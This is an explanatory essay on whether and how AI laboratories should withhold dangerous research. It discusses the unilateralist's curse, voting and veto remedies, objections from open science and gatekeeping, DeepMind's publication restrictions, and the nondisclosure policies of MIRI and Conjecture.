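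The 65% figure depends on the teams making their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they may overlook the same danger. If all ten teams always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be only 10%, as with a single team, but no team would be left to object when a mistake happened. A shared norm can have this effect too, since everyone who uses a checklist that omits a danger may miss that danger.

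Competition can instead raise the chance that at least one team publishes by mistake, because a team that knows its rivals are holding back may become keener to publish first. At the extreme, exactly one of the ten teams makes the mistake each time, so somebody always publishes even though each team is still wrong only 10% of the time. That chance could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how the teams' mistakes are related.

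Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. The first is for the groups to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, but this is difficult with a dangerous discovery because telling nine other teams about it already spreads it.

The second is for each group to correct for the curse by itself, and publish only if the benefits seem to exceed the harm by a clear margin. In one version of the model, the margin is about half the size of a typical error if two groups could act, and about equal to it if four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that not every group that acts alone is therefore subject to the curse, since a rational one would allow for it. But a group has to know roughly how many others could publish, and AI laboratories often don't know this, as OpenAI didn't when it announced GPT-2.

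The third remedy is to defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote. If ten teams voted, at least six would have to make the mistake before anyone published. If each team had an independent 10% chance of error, that would happen about once in 6,800 cases. Scientists have sometimes accepted collective restraint of this kind. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They waited until scientists had agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

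An obvious objection to shared norms is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends this kind of independence and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also suggest counting the views of everyone affected, which might have favoured Ellsberg. An AI publication norm could restrict instructions for causing harm without restricting evidence that a company has misled the public.

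The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block publication. Suppose a harmless paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. At least one of them will block it about 65% of the time. A norm that gives everyone a veto would suppress a lot of useful research. A majority decision avoids both problems.

### The case against

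Some researchers told the Partnership on AI that the consequences of their work were outside their remit. The best argument for this view is that researchers cannot predict those consequences. Someone who finds a faster way to train neural networks has no special insight into how criminals or governments will behave. The Partnership concedes that researchers "are rarely trained in risk assessment". Still, the researcher may be the only person who knows how little data or money it would take to copy the model. Their limited foresight is a good reason to ask less of researchers and to involve other experts, but researchers should still report what they know.

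Defenders of open science object to restrictions more broadly. According to *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, some of them consider openness a fundamental value and may oppose restrictions on principle. Others value it for its results. The Partnership supports part of their case when it warns that, without openness, researchers risk "falling prey to groupthink". Its advice to restrict publication only in rare cases may satisfy those who value openness for its results, but not those who object on principle.

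People can value both openness and preventing misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles. One principle is that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Another is that restricting access is prudent if misuse is highly likely and would endanger public health or safety. The declaration does not specify how likely or how dangerous the misuse must be, so its supporters could still disagree about almost any model.

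*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes participants who were still divided over whether openness is an end in itself or a means to something else, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional. Companies that publish or host open models mostly defend openness by its results, as DeepSeek did when it published R1 and as Clem Delangue of Hugging Face does when he argues that it favours defenders. Evidence about whether openness helps defenders could strengthen or weaken Delangue's argument, but it would matter much less to someone who thinks openness is right whatever its effects.

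A third group fears gatekeeping. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that publishing less research could give "disproportionate control over AI advances to a few wealthy research groups". Crootof agrees that closed publication favours large institutions. A small university that cannot see a method or use a model falls further behind, while a large company can often build its own version.

Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that clear procedures would reduce this danger, because a laboratory could no longer cite misuse whenever it wanted to withhold something. That works only if people outside the large laboratories help make the decisions, and most of the review boards that might give them a role are still proposals. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, historians go further, drawing on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors to argue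 that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough" and that AI needs democratic oversight. This is a reason to add laws to norms, and to object when a company offers its own norms as a substitute.

The last objection is that norms are futile because somebody else will publish anyway. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Two students at Brown University soon published a copy of the model, which gave some support to the charge of futility.

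Whether restraint is futile depends on who refuses to take part. If a norm made ten well-meaning teams careful enough to cut each one's chance of publishing by mistake from 10% to 1%, the chance that any of them did so would fall from 65% to just under 10%. But if an eleventh team published everything it had, the other ten's restraint would only delay publication. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to prepare, and defenders against hacking have recently had several months.

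There is also good evidence that AI researchers can change their habits without being forced to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers that came with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The increase began before the conferences introduced checklists for reproducible research, so formal rules cannot explain all of it. The study shows that norms can spread quickly in AI, but researchers would have less incentive to adopt a norm of caution, because sharing code can bring them attention and credit, while withholding a model usually means giving up both.

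### Disagreements of fact and of value

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most people who argue about openness disagree less about values than they appear to, and distinguish three beliefs that can lead people with the same values to opposite conclusions.

The first belief concerns risk. Of two researchers who want to prevent harm, one may worry mainly about criminals who obtain a model and the other about a few companies that control it. The second belief concerns whether restrictions work, which the charge of futility disputes. The third concerns the future. Somebody who saw no need to withhold GPT-2 might still have supported withholding it as practice, if they expected much more dangerous models soon.

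Events have largely settled the third disagreement, at least for hacking. In 2019 a sceptic could reasonably call new procedures premature because the models that might need them were a long way off. That argument became untenable with Mythos Preview, though people can still dispute whether norms are the right response.

Some of the objections combine facts and values, so better evidence would narrow the disputes about them without ending them. One combines the factual question of whether researchers can foresee the effects of their work with a value judgement about how much responsibility they bear for effects they did foresee. People who fear gatekeeping predict that large companies would control the norms, and they also judge how much safety would justify the resulting inequality. Two people could agree that a restriction would prevent some fraud and shut out some small laboratories, and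 still disagree about whether to adopt it.

### Norms that serve commerce

Another view is that AI already has norms for withholding research, which mostly protect profits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might abuse AI, observed that researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. The Partnership's list of possible failures includes a company that adopts a very restrictive policy "under the guise of social responsibility".

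Google DeepMind is the best-known recent example. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

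Google's researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind GPT and most other language models. One researcher has since said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher as saying that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out".

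Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All these articles repeat the same *Financial Times* report, so they do not confirm one another. The scientists were also anonymous, though seven people is a fair number for a story about a company's internal rules.

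Broader evidence that companies publish less is weaker. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by 14%. If that is a relative fall, the share would now be about 9.5%. Companies may still be funding more papers than before, because the total number of AI papers has grown so quickly. Counting papers also gives a landmark such as the transformer paper the same weight as a minor improvement, so the share would barely change if companies withheld only their best ideas.

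### Telling caution from secrecy

When a company says it withheld research out of caution, outsiders cannot know its motives, but they can check whether the research could plausibly help someone cause harm. A finding that Google's model does worse than a competitor's would be of little use to a criminal, so caution is a poor explanation for hiding it. The case is less clear for research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If it described ways around the safeguards, DeepMind might have had a good reason to delay publication while OpenAI fixed those safeguards.

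A delay meant as a precaution should end when the danger has passed or a defence is ready. A standard six-month wait for "strategic" papers looks more like a way to protect a commercial lead, although it could give defenders time as a side effect.

What the company discloses about the work it withholds also matters. Crootof points out that openness can take many forms. A company can keep its code private and still describe what a system can do, how it tested the system and why it is holding something back. Others can then judge whether the danger seems real. If the company refuses to share this information, they have little reason to believe it is being responsible.

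Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual account of its safety. On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson said that a report and a model card, which describes a model and its tests, were "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had still not published the card a week later. Caution presumably does not explain the delay, because a cautious company would have delayed the model too. OpenAI had also been weeks late with a similar document for its Deep Research model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

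Finally, outsiders can ask what the decision cost the company. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave up sales to most potential customers. That makes its concern about hacking more believable, even though the announcement also brought it publicity. An embargo that keeps useful ideas from competitors costs a company much less. A decision can serve both safety and profit, and none of these checks can prove a motive, but a company that fails most of them should not get credit for caution.

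### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Publishing it poses a distinct problem, because an insight into how to control a system may also show how to build a more powerful one. Sharing that insight may help other safety teams but leave them less time before dangerous systems arrive. Two organisations have responded by keeping most of this work, or its most sensitive parts, private.

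The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its researchers would publish a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected publication to improve safety. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update*.

Soares thought MIRI should widely share any alignment insight that resembled interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits so that users know how large an error could be. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Publishing an insight that resembled probability theory, however, might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Probability theory helped researchers discover modern machine learning, although nobody could have predicted that from the early theory.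 Soares thought it very hard to tell the two kinds of insight apart in advance, and he took this as a reason to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI also meant the policy to speed up its own research. Soares wrote that researchers would "flinch away from having insights" if they first had to consider whether each idea was safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get outside criticism and show donors that its work deserved support.

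Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because it would generate "data for the community" about the consequences. The data have been hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI still published some work but warned that it was not representative of the rest.

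Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether criticism from other researchers would have exposed the problem sooner, or whether anything MIRI withheld would have been dangerous. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. MIRI has since made policy and public communication its main priorities.

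Conjecture, an alignment company that Leahy co-founded, published its own policy in 2022, which classified projects as secret, private or public. Named individuals could know about a secret project, and selected groups about a private one. Staff were to treat a new technical project as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable. Anyone who leaked such information on purpose, including a senior manager, would lose their job.

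Conjecture's reason for limiting access relies on the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even if each has a 99% chance, it is about 74%. Telling fewer people is therefore more effective than it may seem.

The rule for publishing had the opposite weakness. Every member of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve before the company made it public, so one overcautious member could block a harmless result. That may be reasonable if a leak would be catastrophic, but alignment findings prevent harm only if the people who build powerful systems learn about them. Soares acknowledged this too, and expected MIRI to share its useful results eventually.

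Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter, but it does not appear to have published an account of what the policy prevented or how much useful work it delayed. EleutherAI, which Leahy also co-founded, continued to work openly when Conjecture adopted its policy, so he did not apply one rule to all research. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

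*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) cites Conjecture's policy and says most AI companies probably have similar policies but keep them private. A modest shared norm would be for every laboratory to publish its rules on withholding research, as MIRI and Conjecture did. Publishing the rules would not reveal any of the withheld work, and staff and outside critics could point out when a laboratory broke them.
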